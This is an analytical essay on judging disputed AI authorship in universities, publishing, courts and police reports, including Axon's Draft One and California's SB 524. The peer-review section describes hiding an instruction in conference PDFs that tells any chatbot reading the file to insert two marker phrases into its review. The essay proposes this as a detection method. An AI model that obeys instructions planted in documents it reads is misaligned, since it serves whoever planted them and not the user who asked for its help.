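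The Minnesota Court of Appeals affirmed Yang's expulsion on 2 February 2026, five days after Newby's victory. Brown (2026) reports in *U of M expulsion over alleged AI cheating upheld on appeal* that Yang objected to an AI-probability score in the evidence, but the panel had not relied on detectors. It had trusted the graders' ability to recognise AI writing, and pointed to irrelevant sources, missing citations and inconsistencies in Yang's testimony. Yang also complained that he received a link to some of the AI-generated evidence only at the end of the hearing. The court replied that he had known about the AI evidence and the charges for months.

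A federal court had already dismissed his claim that the process violated the Constitution. It held that his procedural complaints were premature because he had not yet used every remedy available under state law.

Minnesota gave Yang much more opportunity to defend himself than Adelphi gave Newby, which explains much of the difference in results. Minnesota's evidence still had weak points. The value of a match with ChatGPT's output as evidence depends on how many attempts the graders made, and people's confidence that they can recognize AI writing is a poor guide to their accuracy. During the hearing, Yang's advocate tried to generate new ChatGPT answers to challenge the comparison, but the chair stopped the demonstration because the committee "does not create new evidence". That rule is fair only if the university gives the accused person its prompts and outputs, including the failed attempts,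 early enough to run the same test before the hearing.

Yang also complained that the university had disclosed his private data to ChatGPT and an AI detector. The administrative law judge dismissed that complaint, partly because the exam answers in his exhibits didn't identify him. Anyone who submits a student's work to these tools should remove the name first.

Other cases are unresolved, including a business student's suit for breach of contract and discrimination, which was continuing after the judge refused an injunction, according to Poets & Quants' *Judge Denies Injunction in Yale EMBA Student's AI-Linked Suspension* (2026). In England and Wales, students can avoid much of this expense by complaining to the OIA, the student ombudsman, once they have exhausted the university's own process. The OIA's position is that the university must prove its case, which would have conflicted with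 Adelphi's approach, where, as Oelze described it, students were responsible by default.

### The Dartmouth provost

*Who Wrote This?*, by Santiago Schnell, argues that a finished text can't reveal how it was written. Schnell was provost of Dartmouth College until October 2026 and resigned after an inquiry into his own use of AI. Readers can check his mathematical limit on detectors without trusting him, but they should know about the inquiry when considering his views on detectors.

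The accusations against Dartmouth provost Schnell began when the news site Semafor ran the AI detector Pangram on a column about AI cheating that he had written for the Washington Post. *Dartmouth Provost Resigns Over AI Use* (Palmer, 2026) reports the result as at least 80 per cent AI-generated, while *Dartmouth provost resigns following accusations he used artificial intelligence for writing* (ABC News, 2026) reports it as entirely AI-written. The student newspaper then reported a figure of 96 per cent across nine articles. It also tested his writing from before ChatGPT, which was classified as human-written. Schnell said that AI had not replaced his research, judgement or authorship.

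Dartmouth's president appointed a committee, which set the detector results aside. Its *Review of Concerns Regarding AI Use by Provost Santiago Schnell* (2026) relied instead on emails and the logs of Schnell's college Claude account. For one chemistry paper, the logs showed that he had asked Claude to correct the manuscript's files, revise a figure and check a response that ChatGPT had drafted. The publisher required authors to disclose such use, and Schnell had disclosed nothing. He said he had relied on instructions from before 2025, but the committee found that the publisher had required disclosure since at least 2023. When he wrote to the journal in October to correct the omission, he mentioned ChatGPT but not Claude.

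The logs were much better evidence than the 96 per cent figure because they showed what Schnell had asked AI to do. They were also relevant to the disclosure rule. His defence that the ideas were his own doesn't answer a charge that he failed to disclose AI use, though it might answer one that he wasn't the author.

The inquiry is a less suitable model for a disciplinary hearing. The committee reviewed only some of Schnell's 30 or more publications, and all five members had ties to Dartmouth. Schnell handed over his work laptop but not the logs of his personal AI accounts, and the committee was never able to interview him. It said it was not following formal complaint procedures, and it recommended no discipline. Schnell resigned the day after the report's date. Dartmouth's *An Update on the Provost Review* (2026) describes the resignation as his own decision.

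The College Fix's *Provost resigned after probe over AI use* (2026) reports that scholars criticized Dartmouth for lacking clear rules on AI use. That is a fair objection to judging the provost by broad codes of ethics, but it does little to weaken the finding on the chemistry paper, because the publisher had a specific written rule.

### *Shy Girl*

Mia Ballard published the horror novel *Shy Girl* independently in February 2025. Hachette released it in the UK that November and planned an American edition for the following spring. Readers complained about the prose for months (Publishers Weekly, 2026). In March 2026 The New York Times presented Hachette with evidence of AI use. Hachette cancelled the American edition a day later, after what it called a thorough review (The Washington Times, 2026). It also withdrew the British edition, which had sold 1,800 print copies, according to The Nightly's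 *Buzzy Horror novel Shy Girl cancelled for AI use*.

Ballard denied writing the book with AI and said that an acquaintance hired to edit the self-published version had used it.

The public evidence can't settle that dispute. Writeo's *Hachette Pulled a Novel Over AI Accusations* (2026), a software vendor's blog post, says a detector scored the manuscript at 78 per cent machine-generated. Even if the score is right, it can't distinguish a novel a chatbot drafted from one an editor fed through a chatbot. The A.V. Club's *Hachette yanks horror novel Shy Girl from shelves* blurs the same distinction, saying in one line that Hachette found large portions "passed through an AI" and in another that they were "AI-generated". Ballard's original draft and the file the editor returned would be far more informative.

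Hachette does not appear to have published its findings. If readers no longer trust a book, its publisher may drop it without proving who wrote it. But if the publisher accuses the author of breaking a promise in the contract, it should identify the promise and the passages that allegedly broke it, since the accusation could hurt the author's chances with every other publisher. An author who promised that the whole text was human-written might have broken that promise without deceiving anyone, if an editor used AI on the text.

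### Peer reviewers

A scientific conference may have to check thousands of reviews in a few weeks, so it can't interview every suspect. If it bans reviewers from using AI, it can hide an instruction in each PDF it sends them, telling any chatbot that reads the file to include two particular phrases in its review. The organisers draw the phrases at random from a list of 1,000, which allows 499,500 pairs. Even if a review written without AI happened to contain two phrases from the list, the chance that they were the assigned pair would be about 1 in 500,000.

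Finding the hidden instruction's phrases in a review would be strong evidence that a chatbot had processed the paper and that some of its output had reached the review. It wouldn't show whether the reviewer had used the chatbot to evaluate the paper or only to summarise it. That difference could decide the case if the rule allows summaries, but it doesn't matter if the rule bans all AI use. Innocent explanations also need to be ruled out. For example, a blind reviewer's screen reader might read the instruction aloud, and the reviewer might take it for a genuine request from the organisers. The absence of the phrases proves little, because many chatbots wouldn't follow the instruction and a careful user could delete the phrases.

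A conference can discard a suspect review at once, since the paper's authors need a replacement quickly, but it should wait for the reviewer's reply before imposing a penalty. Rejecting the reviewer's own submission would be especially harsh if it had co-authors, who took no part in the review.

### A procedure for contested cases

Suppose a student submits an essay on the repeal of the Corn Laws, Britain's tariffs on imported grain. The course allows AI for proofreading but not for drafting, and a detector flags the essay. The university could proceed as follows:

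1. *State the rule.* Quote the rule in force when the student submitted the essay, and say what the student did to break it. A student can answer "a chatbot drafted paragraphs three to six", but can hardly answer "AI use".
2. *Disclose the evidence.* Send the full detector report, the results of any other tests and all the prompts behind any comparison with a chatbot. Allow about a week for a reply, and let the student bring an adviser.
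3. *Ask for process records.* Request the version history, notes and any chats about this essay, but not the student's whole chatbot account. Consider whatever the student offers, even if it is only a rival detector's score.
4. *Discuss the essay.* Ask how the student wrote it as well as what it means.
5. *Use an independent decider.* Choose someone who neither made the accusation nor gathered the evidence, and send any appeal to someone else again.
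6. *Record the reasons.* Explain which evidence was persuasive, what the decider made of the student's evidence, and why the finding is more likely than not.

The last step is easy to neglect. The officer in *Newby* rejected the appeal, saying that the professor's evidence and reasoning "meet our standards of evidence". A sentence explaining why the two contrary detector scores were unpersuasive would have removed one of the judge's objections. It might have been easy to write, because nobody had shown how accurate those detectors were.

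The discussion in step 4 should take place soon, while the student still remembers the work. Questions about the process are usually better than a quiz on the subject:

| Question | Answer that would help the student | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Where did you find the pamphlet you quote in paragraph four? | A library record or a photograph of the page | A chatbot may have suggested the pamphlet first |
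| What did you cut? | A section that appears in an earlier version | Some writers cut very little |
| What did you ask the AI to proofread? | A chat containing the student's own paragraphs | The student may have deleted the chat in good faith |
| Would your argument change if grain had been cheap in 1845? | A reasoned reply that goes beyond the essay | A student can study an essay that a chatbot wrote |

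Hesitation under questioning is poor evidence of undisclosed AI use. A student with autism, a stammer or limited spoken English may explain an essay badly despite having written every word, so the university should offer written questions or extra time. A fluent answer doesn't prove innocence either, but a student who names a source, produces their notes on it and explains why they moved a paragraph gives the university specific details to check.

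### Is this too expensive for routine cases?

A department can't hold hundreds of hearings, but most cases should end before a hearing is needed. If 200 essays are flagged in a term and each leads to a 20-minute conversation, the conversations take about 67 hours. If 30 students still dispute the charge and an independent decider spends two hours on each case, the total rises to about 127 hours, a burden that a large department can manage.

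Teachers can also resolve a doubt without accusing anyone, for example by asking the student to write a short supervised piece on the same topic. This should replace a charge of misconduct, with no penalty or note on the student's record. Steptoe mentions that some professors now hold oral examinations or have moved writing into the classroom, which prevents many of these disputes.

Skipping steps can also be expensive. According to EdScoop, Newby's family spent more than $100,000 on legal costs over a sanction that amounted to a workshop. An adviser and a second decider would have cost Adelphi very little by comparison. The full procedure matters most when the penalty is a suspension, an expulsion or a cancelled book. An organisation that can't afford the procedure in those cases should impose a lighter penalty.

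### Do missing drafts become proof of guilt?

A university that asks for drafts may start to suspect anyone who has none, but missing drafts are usually weak evidence of guilt. Suppose 60 per cent of honest students and 80 per cent of those who had a chatbot write the essay cannot produce drafts. Missing drafts are then only 1.33 times as likely if the student is guilty. Someone who initially thought there was a 50 per cent chance of guilt should raise that estimate to 57 per cent. The result depends on percentages that few universities have measured.

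Missing drafts are stronger evidence of undisclosed AI use if the course told students beforehand that they had to write in a program that saves versions automatically. If 5 per cent of honest students then lacked a version history, compared with 50 per cent of those who hid their AI use, the dishonest students would be ten times as likely to lack one. Whoever decides the case would still have to ask why the history was missing, because a student might have lost a laptop or written the first draft by hand.

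Refusing to hand over a record is different from never having had one, though a student may have good reasons to keep a chatbot account private. In its finding on the chemistry paper, the Dartmouth committee sensibly reported Schnell's refusal to provide his personal logs as a limit on what it knew, and based the finding on the logs it had. A university should likewise treat a student's lack of drafts as a limit on what it knows, and dismiss the charge if the remaining evidence doesn't prove it.

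## Deciding whether a signed statement is the signer's own

A university that lacks a student's drafts has to work out who chose the words. A court often has less need to know who chose the words of a signed document, because the signature makes the signer responsible for them either way. But a signature doesn't show whose memory or judgement the words express. A witness can sign a chatbot's sentence about something the witness never remembered, and still face punishment if it is false.

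For some documents, it is enough that the signer is responsible for the text. In *L'Estrange v Graucob* (1934), an English court held a café owner to the small print of an order for a cigarette machine, although she had not read it. A contract creates obligations, so the court didn't need to know what she had in mind when she signed. A witness statement, however, reports what someone saw or heard, so it is useful only if the account comes from that person.

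Suppose the engineer in the warehouse case asks a chatbot to draft a witness statement for the trial, based on the safety report. The draft includes the sentence "I checked every bolt by hand." The engineer usually does check the bolts, so the sentence seems right, and the engineer signs. The engineer is now responsible for the statement, but the judge still can't tell whether the engineer remembers checking the bolts on 3 March or just found the sentence plausible.

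### A lawyer's brief

Junior colleagues often write briefs for others to sign, since readers don't rely on a brief for the signer's own memories. The signer's job is to make sure the contents are accurate. In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, Elrod (2026) applied that duty to a reply brief drafted with AI. Heather Hersh was the only lawyer who signed the brief, which was filed in the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas. The judges listed 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements of law or fact, and on 18 February 2026 they ordered Hersh to pay $2,500.

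The court found, without using a detector, that AI had written a substantial portion of the brief, if not all of it. Hersh first said that she had relied on publicly available versions of the cases, and later named six legal databases. One carries no case summaries. The judges read the summaries in three others and found none of the quotations. The last two were generative AI products. Hersh then admitted using AI, but said she had used it only to organise her arguments and break up long paragraphs. The judges did not believe that her use was so limited.

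That finding mattered mainly because it bore on her candour. The court said it would probably have been more lenient if she had accepted responsibility at the start. She would have broken her duty to check the quotations just as clearly if an intern had invented them. In 2024 the same court had considered making lawyers certify either that they had used no generative AI or that a person had checked its output. It dropped the idea after public comment, in which many commenters argued that existing rules already required accurate filings.

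Hersh's side had won the appeal six weeks before the sanction, but a brief can mislead the court about the law even when it is right about the result.

### Affidavits and witness statements

In New South Wales, Australia, the NSW Government Gazette's *Practice Note SC Gen 23* (2025) bars people from using generative AI to generate the content of affidavits, witness statements and character references, which should reflect a person's own knowledge. Nobody may use it to alter, embellish, strengthen, dilute or rephrase a witness's evidence, but they may use it to prepare for drafting. Mondaq (2024) notes that the first version also called for a statement that the writer had not used AI.

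The restriction took effect on 3 February 2025. The state's District Court adopted it from the same day, and its Local Court followed on 12 January 2026, according to the Local Court of NSW's *Practice Note*. The Chief Justice invited comments on the Supreme Court's practice note in November 2025 (Bell (2025), in *Statement regarding use of Gen AI*), but the Law Society of NSW's *Court Protocols on AI* (2026) still listed it as that court's protocol in May 2026.

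England is considering a narrower rule. In February 2026 a working group of the Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil procedure, proposed a declaration that AI had not been used to prepare a trial witness statement. In its final report, published in October, the group instead recommended that witnesses of fact declare that no AI tool had "generated or influenced" the statement's "substantive content". Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use" to court* (2026) reports that the group was concerned with the result of using AI rather than the use itself. Lawyers would not have to make a declaration about their written arguments. The committee that writes the civil procedure rules has yet to turn these recommendations into a practice direction.

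| What the witness does with AI | New South Wales | England, if the proposal becomes a rule |
|---|---|---|
| Sorts old emails into a timeline before drafting | Allowed as preparation | Probably allowed, unless the timeline shapes the account |
| Has a finished account reworded so that it reads better | Banned | Allowed if the substance stays the same |
| Accepts a detail that the chatbot suggested | Banned | The witness can't truthfully sign the declaration |

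The English proposal more directly addresses what a judge cares about, whether the evidence is still the witness's own. It also accommodates a witness who remembers events well but writes English badly. The New South Wales rule is easier to enforce, because a log showing that a chatbot rephrased the affidavit proves the breach. Under the English wording, someone would also have to decide whether the rephrasing changed the substance. Even cutting two words can change it, as when "I think the platform moved" becomes "the platform moved" and the witness's doubt is lost.

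Witnesses may not know what influenced them. Law360's *Lawyers Left Guessing On AI Influence In Witness Statements* reports lawyers' concern that even routine preparation and research could fall within the English test. If the engineer asked a chatbot in May how platforms usually fail and later handwrote a statement mentioning a cracked weld, it would be hard for anyone to tell whether that detail came from memory or from the chatbot.

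A court can compare a witness's testimony with an account recorded before the witness used AI. Legal Futures' *Civil and criminal courts put focus on witnesses' use of AI* (2026) describes a rape trial in Lewes, England, in which the only prosecution witness had used AI to prepare for cross-examination. The witness's phone held a summary of the night in question, a list of likely questions and suggested answers. The trial judge treated this as improper coaching and stopped the case. The Court of Appeal reversed the ruling. The witness had given a recorded interview to the police long before using AI, so only the answers in cross-examination were in doubt, and the jury could read the AI material for itself. The court still said that witnesses should be firmly discouraged from preparing this way.

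In *R v Gibson*, decided in September 2026, a police officer had used Microsoft Copilot to write the victim's statement. Jerome Gibson had pleaded guilty to wounding or injuring someone, threatening with a knife and damaging property. Dolan and Hill (2026) explain in *AI-generated statements condemned by the Court of Appeal* that the officer gave Copilot the transcript of the victim's interview and asked for the most impactful statement possible. The officer wanted it to meet the sentencing guideline's test for higher harm, and told Copilot that the aim was "the highest sentence and the most tear-jerking" statement.

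The Court of Appeal called this "deplorable" and said that no officer should ever prepare a witness statement in this way, but it did not reduce the sentence. The sentencing judge had recognised the statement as rhetoric and relied only on two points from the victim's own interview: that Gibson had worn a balaclava and that she feared he meant to kill her. Without the interview transcript, the judge could not have told the victim's fear from Copilot's version of it.

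Dolan and Hill point out that witnesses have never had to type their own statements. Officers and lawyers routinely write them, and a witness may sign one after reading it or hearing it read aloud. The statement must accurately reflect the witness's own uninfluenced evidence and must not argue the case. An officer who wrote the same tear-jerking statement without Copilot would have broken the same rule, but it would have taken longer and left no prompt as evidence of the purpose.

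### An expert's report and an arbitrator's award

Courts want experts for their judgement more than for their memory. In *Kohls v. Ellison*, a challenge to Minnesota's law against election deepfakes, the state relied on a declaration by Jeff Hancock, a Stanford professor who studies deception and technology. The declaration, which Hancock had signed under penalty of perjury, cited two articles that did not exist and named the wrong authors for a third. He had used GPT-4o while drafting, and explained that the model had apparently invented citations where he had left reminders to add them.

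In January 2025 Judge Laura Provinzino excluded the declaration and refused to let the state file a corrected one. She accepted that Hancock had not meant to mislead anyone, and she did not find that GPT-4o had formed his opinions, which he stood by. But courts rely on experts partly because they check their sources, and the false citations showed that Hancock had not checked all of his. The exclusion did not decide the dispute over the law, which the judge declined to block that day on other grounds.

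The English working group would require experts to disclose any influence AI had, and witnesses of fact to declare that it had none. The Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use* says experts would have to make this disclosure when AI had generated or influenced the substantive content of their report, and give enough detail for the other side to test the evidence. The difference makes sense because an expert may reasonably use AI to search a large set of documents, as the team in the Shell lawsuit did, and the other side can then examine the method, while a witness has no method to examine. So's (2026) *UK judge instructs expert witnesses to be transparent about AI use* reports that one English judge has already told experts to be open about their use of AI. New South Wales is stricter and requires an expert to get the court's permission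 before using AI to write a report.

Whether the signer used their own judgement matters more when the signer is an arbitrator, because the parties agreed to have that particular person decide their dispute. In April 2025, in *LaPaglia v. Valve*, a consumer who had lost an arbitration against the games company Valve asked a federal court in California to set the award aside. The petition alleged that the arbitrator had handed the decision to AI. According to the petition, the arbitrator had told the parties about using ChatGPT to write a short article, had wanted to finish before a trip, and had issued an award containing facts that nobody had put in evidence. The petition also said that ChatGPT had classified a passage from the award as AI-written.

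These were one side's allegations, not findings. The last is nearly worthless as evidence, because a chatbot's opinion about who wrote a paragraph has no measured error rate. The allegation that the award included facts from outside the evidence is more serious, although a tired arbitrator can also make that mistake by confusing two cases. Even proof that ChatGPT wrote every sentence would not show that it chose the winner. An arbitrator might decide the case and then type "Write an award for Valve for these four reasons", or might upload the briefs and ask who should win. The award would look much the same either way, so a court would need the prompts or the arbitrator's notes to tell which happened.

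### A character reference

The writer of a character reference offers personal knowledge and an honest opinion of someone. LSJ's *ChatGPT infiltrates Australian courtroom* describes how Majad Khan and two others took a large quantity of e-cigarettes from a Canberra seller who was expecting A$63,600 and received envelopes of paper made to look like money. At Khan's sentencing in 2024, his lawyer produced a reference from Khan's brother, which Justice David Mossop suspected a chatbot had written. The writer claimed to have known Khan personally and professionally for a long time, although a brother would not normally describe the relationship that way.

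Mossop gave the reference little weight. He said defence lawyers should ask how a reference was written and be ready to tell the court whether a large language model had written or rewritten it. Meridian Lawyers warn that a lawyer who submits such a document without asking may lead the court into error.

The judge did not need to prove that AI wrote the reference. A letter that could describe anyone deserves little weight even if the brother wrote it alone. A brother with poor English might also have used ChatGPT to translate a sincere, detailed letter. Specific events, such as the month when Khan drove their mother to hospital every day, would be the best sign of real knowledge because the court could ask the brother about them.

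LawFuel's *Judge vs ChatGPT* (2026) reports a similar case in New Zealand, where Judge Tom Gilbert sentenced a woman for arson in February 2026. He found her letters of apology suspiciously well written and asked AI to draft a letter of remorse to a judge. A close match would suggest that a chatbot had supplied her wording, although human apologies to judges also tend to resemble one another. It wouldn't show that she felt no remorse, because people who are sorry also ask for help with difficult letters. Her conduct since the fire would be better evidence of whether she was sorry.

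### How Draft One writes a police report

A police report shares features with all these documents. It records what an officer saw, often includes the officer's judgement that a crime took place, and may be the only account a prosecutor reads before bringing a charge. By the trial, months later, the officer may remember little beyond what is in the report.

Axon, the largest supplier of police body cameras in the United States, sells a program called Draft One that writes the first version. Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026), revised in May, sets out the process:

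1. The officer stops recording. The camera's audio uploads automatically, and Axon's software transcribes it. A draft is available about five minutes later.
2. The officer selects one or more recordings, then enters the type of incident, the seriousness of the charge, whether anyone was arrested and the length of draft wanted.
3. The program suggests missing details. The officer can type or speak extra notes, which Draft One works into the story.
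4. Draft One writes the narrative, leaving bracketed gaps where the audio doesn't supply a fact.
5. The officer edits the draft, types their name under an acknowledgement and submits the report or copies it into another system.

Draft One works only from speech. If a suspect silently raises a fist, the draft can include the gesture only if someone mentions it aloud or the officer adds it. Axon therefore advises officers to describe events out loud while recording.

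By default, Draft One writes the narrative in the first person, so it writes "I saw" before the officer has written anything. An agency can also let officers create drafts from colleagues' recordings. When an agency adds a new category of user, people in it can by default read transcripts and use Draft One but can't watch the video. An officer in that position could sign a first-person account based on a colleague's recording without having watched it. Agencies can change these settings, so a defence lawyer should ask which ones applied on the day.

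Axon lets an agency have Draft One insert absurd sentences, such as one about highly trained squirrels, which the officer must delete before submitting the report. The agency can also require the officer to change a set share of the words, from 10 to 40 per cent. Neither safeguard shows that the officer checked the draft against their own memory. Moving words counts as changing them, so an officer could meet a 10 per cent requirement on a 400-word draft by moving one 40-word paragraph. A third safeguard is that Draft One is off by default for felonies and for incidents that led to an arrest, but an agency can turn it on for both.

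The standard acknowledgement has the officer confirm that the report is "an accurate representation of my recollection of the reported events". This is a good statement of adoption because it refers to memory as well as accuracy, but an agency can replace the wording. In one version of the software, officers can copy up to half of a draft, 250 characters at a time, before they have to sign.

### The missing first drafts

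In July 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, published an investigation based on police records and Axon's manuals. It found that Draft One saved neither its first draft nor any later version. Once an officer had pasted the text into another system and closed the window, the only way to establish which words the AI had written was to ask the officer. If the report said that a suspect "made a threatening gesture", the phrase might have been the officer's observation or the AI's guess.

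Axon's senior product manager for generative AI had already said at a recorded discussion that the company didn't store the original draft "by design", because "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches" for police customers and prosecutors. Another Axon representative compared Draft One to a word processor, since nobody expects an officer to save every version while typing. The EFF replied that a typed draft has one author, whereas a Draft One report combines a company's output with an officer's edits. The EFF's argument is stronger, because a discarded AI draft, unlike an officer's own discarded sentences, may be the only evidence that part of the account didn't begin with the officer.

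Some police forces could not identify which reports had involved AI. The police in Lafayette, Indiana, told the EFF that they had no way to list them. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, found more than 3,000 such reports from about four months, because each carried a disclosure that staff could search for.

Axon has since added a report that agencies can run to see all their officers' use of Draft One. American agencies can also choose to keep the original AI drafts, a feature Axon scheduled for December 2025 and attributed to new legislation.

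| Item | What the current system keeps |
|---|---|
| Request for a draft | The user, the time and the recordings used |
| Incident type, charge level and arrest | The answers given with each request, including any change made to get past a block |
| Notes the officer typed or spoke | Only the fact that the officer provided some |
| Original AI draft | The text, if the agency has turned this feature on; it is off by default |
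| The officer's edits | Nothing between the original draft and the final report |
| Acknowledgement | The officer's signature and the full wording |

The second row could be useful in court. If an officer asked for a draft about a felony, was blocked, and then asked again but described the incident as a misdemeanour, the log would show both requests.

### California's SB 524

California's law took effect on 1 January 2026. The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 524*, tells every law enforcement agency in the state to have a policy on reports that AI wrote fully or partly. It has four main requirements:

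- *Disclosure.* The report must name each AI program used and state: "This report was written either fully or in part using artificial intelligence."
- *Verification.* The officer who prepared the report must sign to confirm having reviewed it and that its facts are true and correct.
- *First draft.* The agency must keep the first draft for as long as it keeps the official report.
- *Audit trail.* For the same period, the agency must keep a record of who used AI to create the report and of any video or audio used.

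The enacted law defines the first draft as the initial text "produced solely by artificial intelligence", so an agency can comply without keeping a record of what the officer did between that draft and the signature. The law does not require agencies to keep every draft or to record everyone who edited the report. Those requirements come from earlier versions of the bill, which some summaries still describe.

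The law also covers less than its title suggests. It applies to programs that write narratives from body-camera or vehicle-camera recordings, or from an officer's dictated report. It may not cover an officer who types rough notes into ChatGPT and pastes the reply into a report. A law firm's guide, *SB 524*, notes that the law does not cover every use of AI. The section also does not set a penalty or require courts to exclude a report that breaks its rules.

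Under the law, only the signed report counts as the officer's statement, so a defence lawyer can't treat the AI draft as the officer's earlier account and accuse the officer of changing their story. The lawyer can still ask why the officer kept one sentence and rewrote another.

### Comparing the first draft with the signed report

Suppose a California officer arrests a man outside a bar after a woman says he pushed her. The officer gives Draft One some spoken notes before it generates the narrative. The defence lawyer obtains the first draft, the signed report, the audit trail and the recording.

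| First AI draft | Signed report | Recording | What the lawyer can ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| "He admitted pushing her." | Unchanged | The man says "yeah" while the officer is still talking | Does the officer remember an admission, or only the draft? |
| A gap for her injuries | "She had a red mark on her left cheek." | Too dark to see her face | Where did the officer see the mark, and who else saw it? |
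| "He spoke calmly." | "He was agitated." | His voice is level | Why did the officer change the description? |
| "He smelled of alcohol." | Unchanged | Nobody mentions alcohol | Did the officer put this in the notes, or did the AI add it? |

The first row is the kind of error the EFF warned about, in which a program treats a man's "yeah" as a confession when he meant only that he was listening. The draft shows that the sentence was there before the officer began editing, and the recording suggests how it got there. In the second row, the officer must have added the mark on the cheek after Draft One left the gap. That doesn't make the sentence false, and it may be the most reliable one in the report because it most clearly came from the officer.

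Nobody can fully resolve the last row from the records. A recording can't capture a smell unless someone mentions it, so either the officer included it in the spoken notes or the AI invented it. The audit trail confirms that the officer gave notes, but Axon doesn't keep their contents. If the trail had shown no notes, the lawyer would have a much better case that the AI added the smell. The lawyer would still have to rule out the report's other fields, which some versions of Draft One also use. The phrase "produced solely by artificial intelligence" is misleading because the first draft may already contain the officer's own words.

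The comparison also leaves out any drafts the officer rejected. Draft One lets officers discard a draft, ask for a longer or shorter one, or add details and try again. Axon's guide describes the saved original as the version an officer reviews before inserting it into the report, but it is unclear whether the system also keeps discarded drafts. If the first draft said the man denied pushing anyone and the third said he admitted it, the defence would want both. California's definition seems to refer to the first draft, so an agency that kept only the third might not have complied.

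The defence can't see how the AI reached its wording either. In *Another Problem With AI-Assisted Police Reports*, a commentary for the American Civil Liberties Union, Stanley (2026) writes that the public knows little about the models Axon uses, how it has trained them or what instructions it gives them. He adds that Axon also sells Tasers and licence-plate readers, so it has an interest in how reports describe those products. He recalls a training presentation in which Vigilant Solutions, a licence-plate reader company, recommended that police leave the technology out of their reports where they could. Stanley doubts that any company is yet using AI to slant reports. A single draft couldn't reveal such a slant, because a researcher would need hundreds of drafts about Taser incidents, with the recordings, to see whether the same details were repeatedly left out.

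The officer's memory is the hardest thing to recover. An officer who reads a fluent first-person account minutes after an arrest may later remember the account instead of the arrest, and may sincerely testify to an admission that never happened. The draft can show that the officer's memory could have changed in this way, but not that it did. A colleague's separate report, written without AI, would be a useful check.

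### When the officer blames the AI

The EFF has also warned that an officer whose testimony contradicts the report could say "the AI wrote that", and that this would be hard to disprove without the first draft. If the draft was saved, the court can check whether it contains the disputed sentence. If it doesn't, the officer added the sentence. If it does, the AI may have written it, but the officer still signed a statement that the facts were true and correct. The excuse then amounts to admitting that the officer vouched for the sentence without checking it, which gives the jury a reason to doubt the rest of the report.

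Utah's law, SB 180, provides less to check. According to the EFF, it requires a disclaimer on any report written wholly or partly by AI, and the officer must certify that they checked the report for accuracy. The EFF describes only California's law as requiring departments to keep the first draft. A defence lawyer in Utah can therefore learn that AI helped write a report but may not be able to find out which sentences it wrote.

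The prosecutor's office in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, has refused to accept any police narrative produced with AI's help. It said it had legitimate concerns about some current products but hoped to be able to rely on such reports in the near future. Refusing them avoids arguments in court about which words are the officer's, but it also means losing any accuracy that a transcript might add to a tired officer's recollection at the end of a shift. Prosecutors can enforce the refusal only if officers admit that they used AI or the report itself reveals it.

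American courts do not appear to have ruled in 2026 on whether a Draft One report should be excluded because of how it was written. A defendant would have the best chance of getting one excluded if the charge depended on one disputed sentence, the first draft contained that sentence, and the recording didn't support it. Even then, a judge might prefer to let the officer testify and have the defense challenge the sentence in cross-examination. The officer would have to say under oath whether they remember the admission, and the defense lawyer could play the recording of the man saying "yeah".

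## Setting up records before a dispute

California law specifies which draft police agencies must keep. Most other organisations have no such rule for ordinary documents, so they have to decide, before anyone complains, which records are worth keeping. The choice depends mainly on who will act on the document and what they could lose if it is wrong.

### Three levels of record

| Level | Typical documents | What to keep |
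|---|---|---|
| Basic | Newsletters, meeting notes, routine letters | The final version and a line disclosing any use of AI |
| Full | Reports, client advice, procedures that staff follow | The basic file, plus the prompts and replies, the first AI draft, later versions and the reviewer's name |
| Sealed | Documents that could lead to a lawsuit, an inquiry or a large payment | The full file, signed and timestamped, with a copy in the hands of someone other than the author |

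The disclosure line should say what the AI did. "Drafted with ChatGPT from site notes; signer checked the figures" is much more useful than "AI was used".

If the engineer in the warehouse case had kept only a basic file, it would contain a report stating a four-tonne limit and an admission that a chatbot drafted the report. The owner could still produce a copy stating five tonnes, and a judge would have little reason to prefer either version. A full file would show that the engineer typed the limit into the first prompt and later removed "approximately" from the sentence that states it. But if that file were stored only on the engineer's laptop, the owner could say that the engineer rebuilt it after the collapse in April. A sealed file would rebut that claim, because its timestamps would predate the collapse and someone else would hold a copy.

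The sealed file's timestamp would also help the owner by supporting the claim that the engineer signed on 5 March, a day after the platform went into use. To limit that damage, a firm should timestamp any draft that someone might act on, as well as the final version.

A report on how much a platform can bear belongs at the sealed level from the start, since people may be standing under it. The file would contain these records:

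| Record | Holder | Keep for | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs of the site notebook | The firm | Platform's life plus six years | Direction |
| Chat export with every branch, including the rejected versions | The firm's records manager | Six years | Composition, direction |
| The chatbot's third version, before any editing | The firm's records manager | Six years | Composition |
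| Saved versions from 3 to 5 March | The firm's document system | Six years | Composition, adoption |
| Review note with the reviewer's name, the checks made and the hash of the version reviewed | The reviewer and the records manager | Platform's life plus six years | Adoption |
| Signed report, with timestamps for it and the 3 March draft | The firm and an outside archive | Platform's life plus six years | Adoption, date, integrity |
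| Email that delivered the report, with the attachment | The firm and the owner | Platform's life plus six years | Date, integrity |

The periods are examples. A firm should base its own on the time limit for suing over its work, which varies from place to place and may not start until someone discovers the damage. Prompts and drafts are kept for less time here because they reveal the most about the writer.

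Someone should export the chat on the day of signing, because the provider may not keep its copy. A sole practitioner with no records manager can email the signed report and its hash to the client, and deposit the other records with a lawyer or an archiving service.

The review note takes the least effort. For the safety report, a note such as "Read version 6 in full, 5 March. Checked load limit against notebook, page 14" would be enough, if the engineer had done both.

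### Storage and staff time

Suppose a firm produces 2,000 documents a year, and each saved version and chat export takes up 100 kilobytes. Documents at the full and sealed levels have a final version and 20 earlier ones, and the firm stores two copies of each sealed file.

| Level | Documents a year | Storage for each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 1,600 | 0.1 MB | 160 MB |
| Full | 350 | 2.2 MB | 770 MB |
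| Sealed | 50 | 4.4 MB | 220 MB |

The total is 1.15 gigabytes a year, or about 7 gigabytes over six years, which fits on a cheap memory stick. Ten 3-megabyte photographs for each of the 400 more important documents would add 12 gigabytes a year, not counting any second copies.

Staff time costs more than storage. If exporting the chat and writing the review note take 15 minutes per document, those 400 documents will take 100 hours a year, which is a good reason not to keep full-level records for every email.

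### Logging under the EU AI Act

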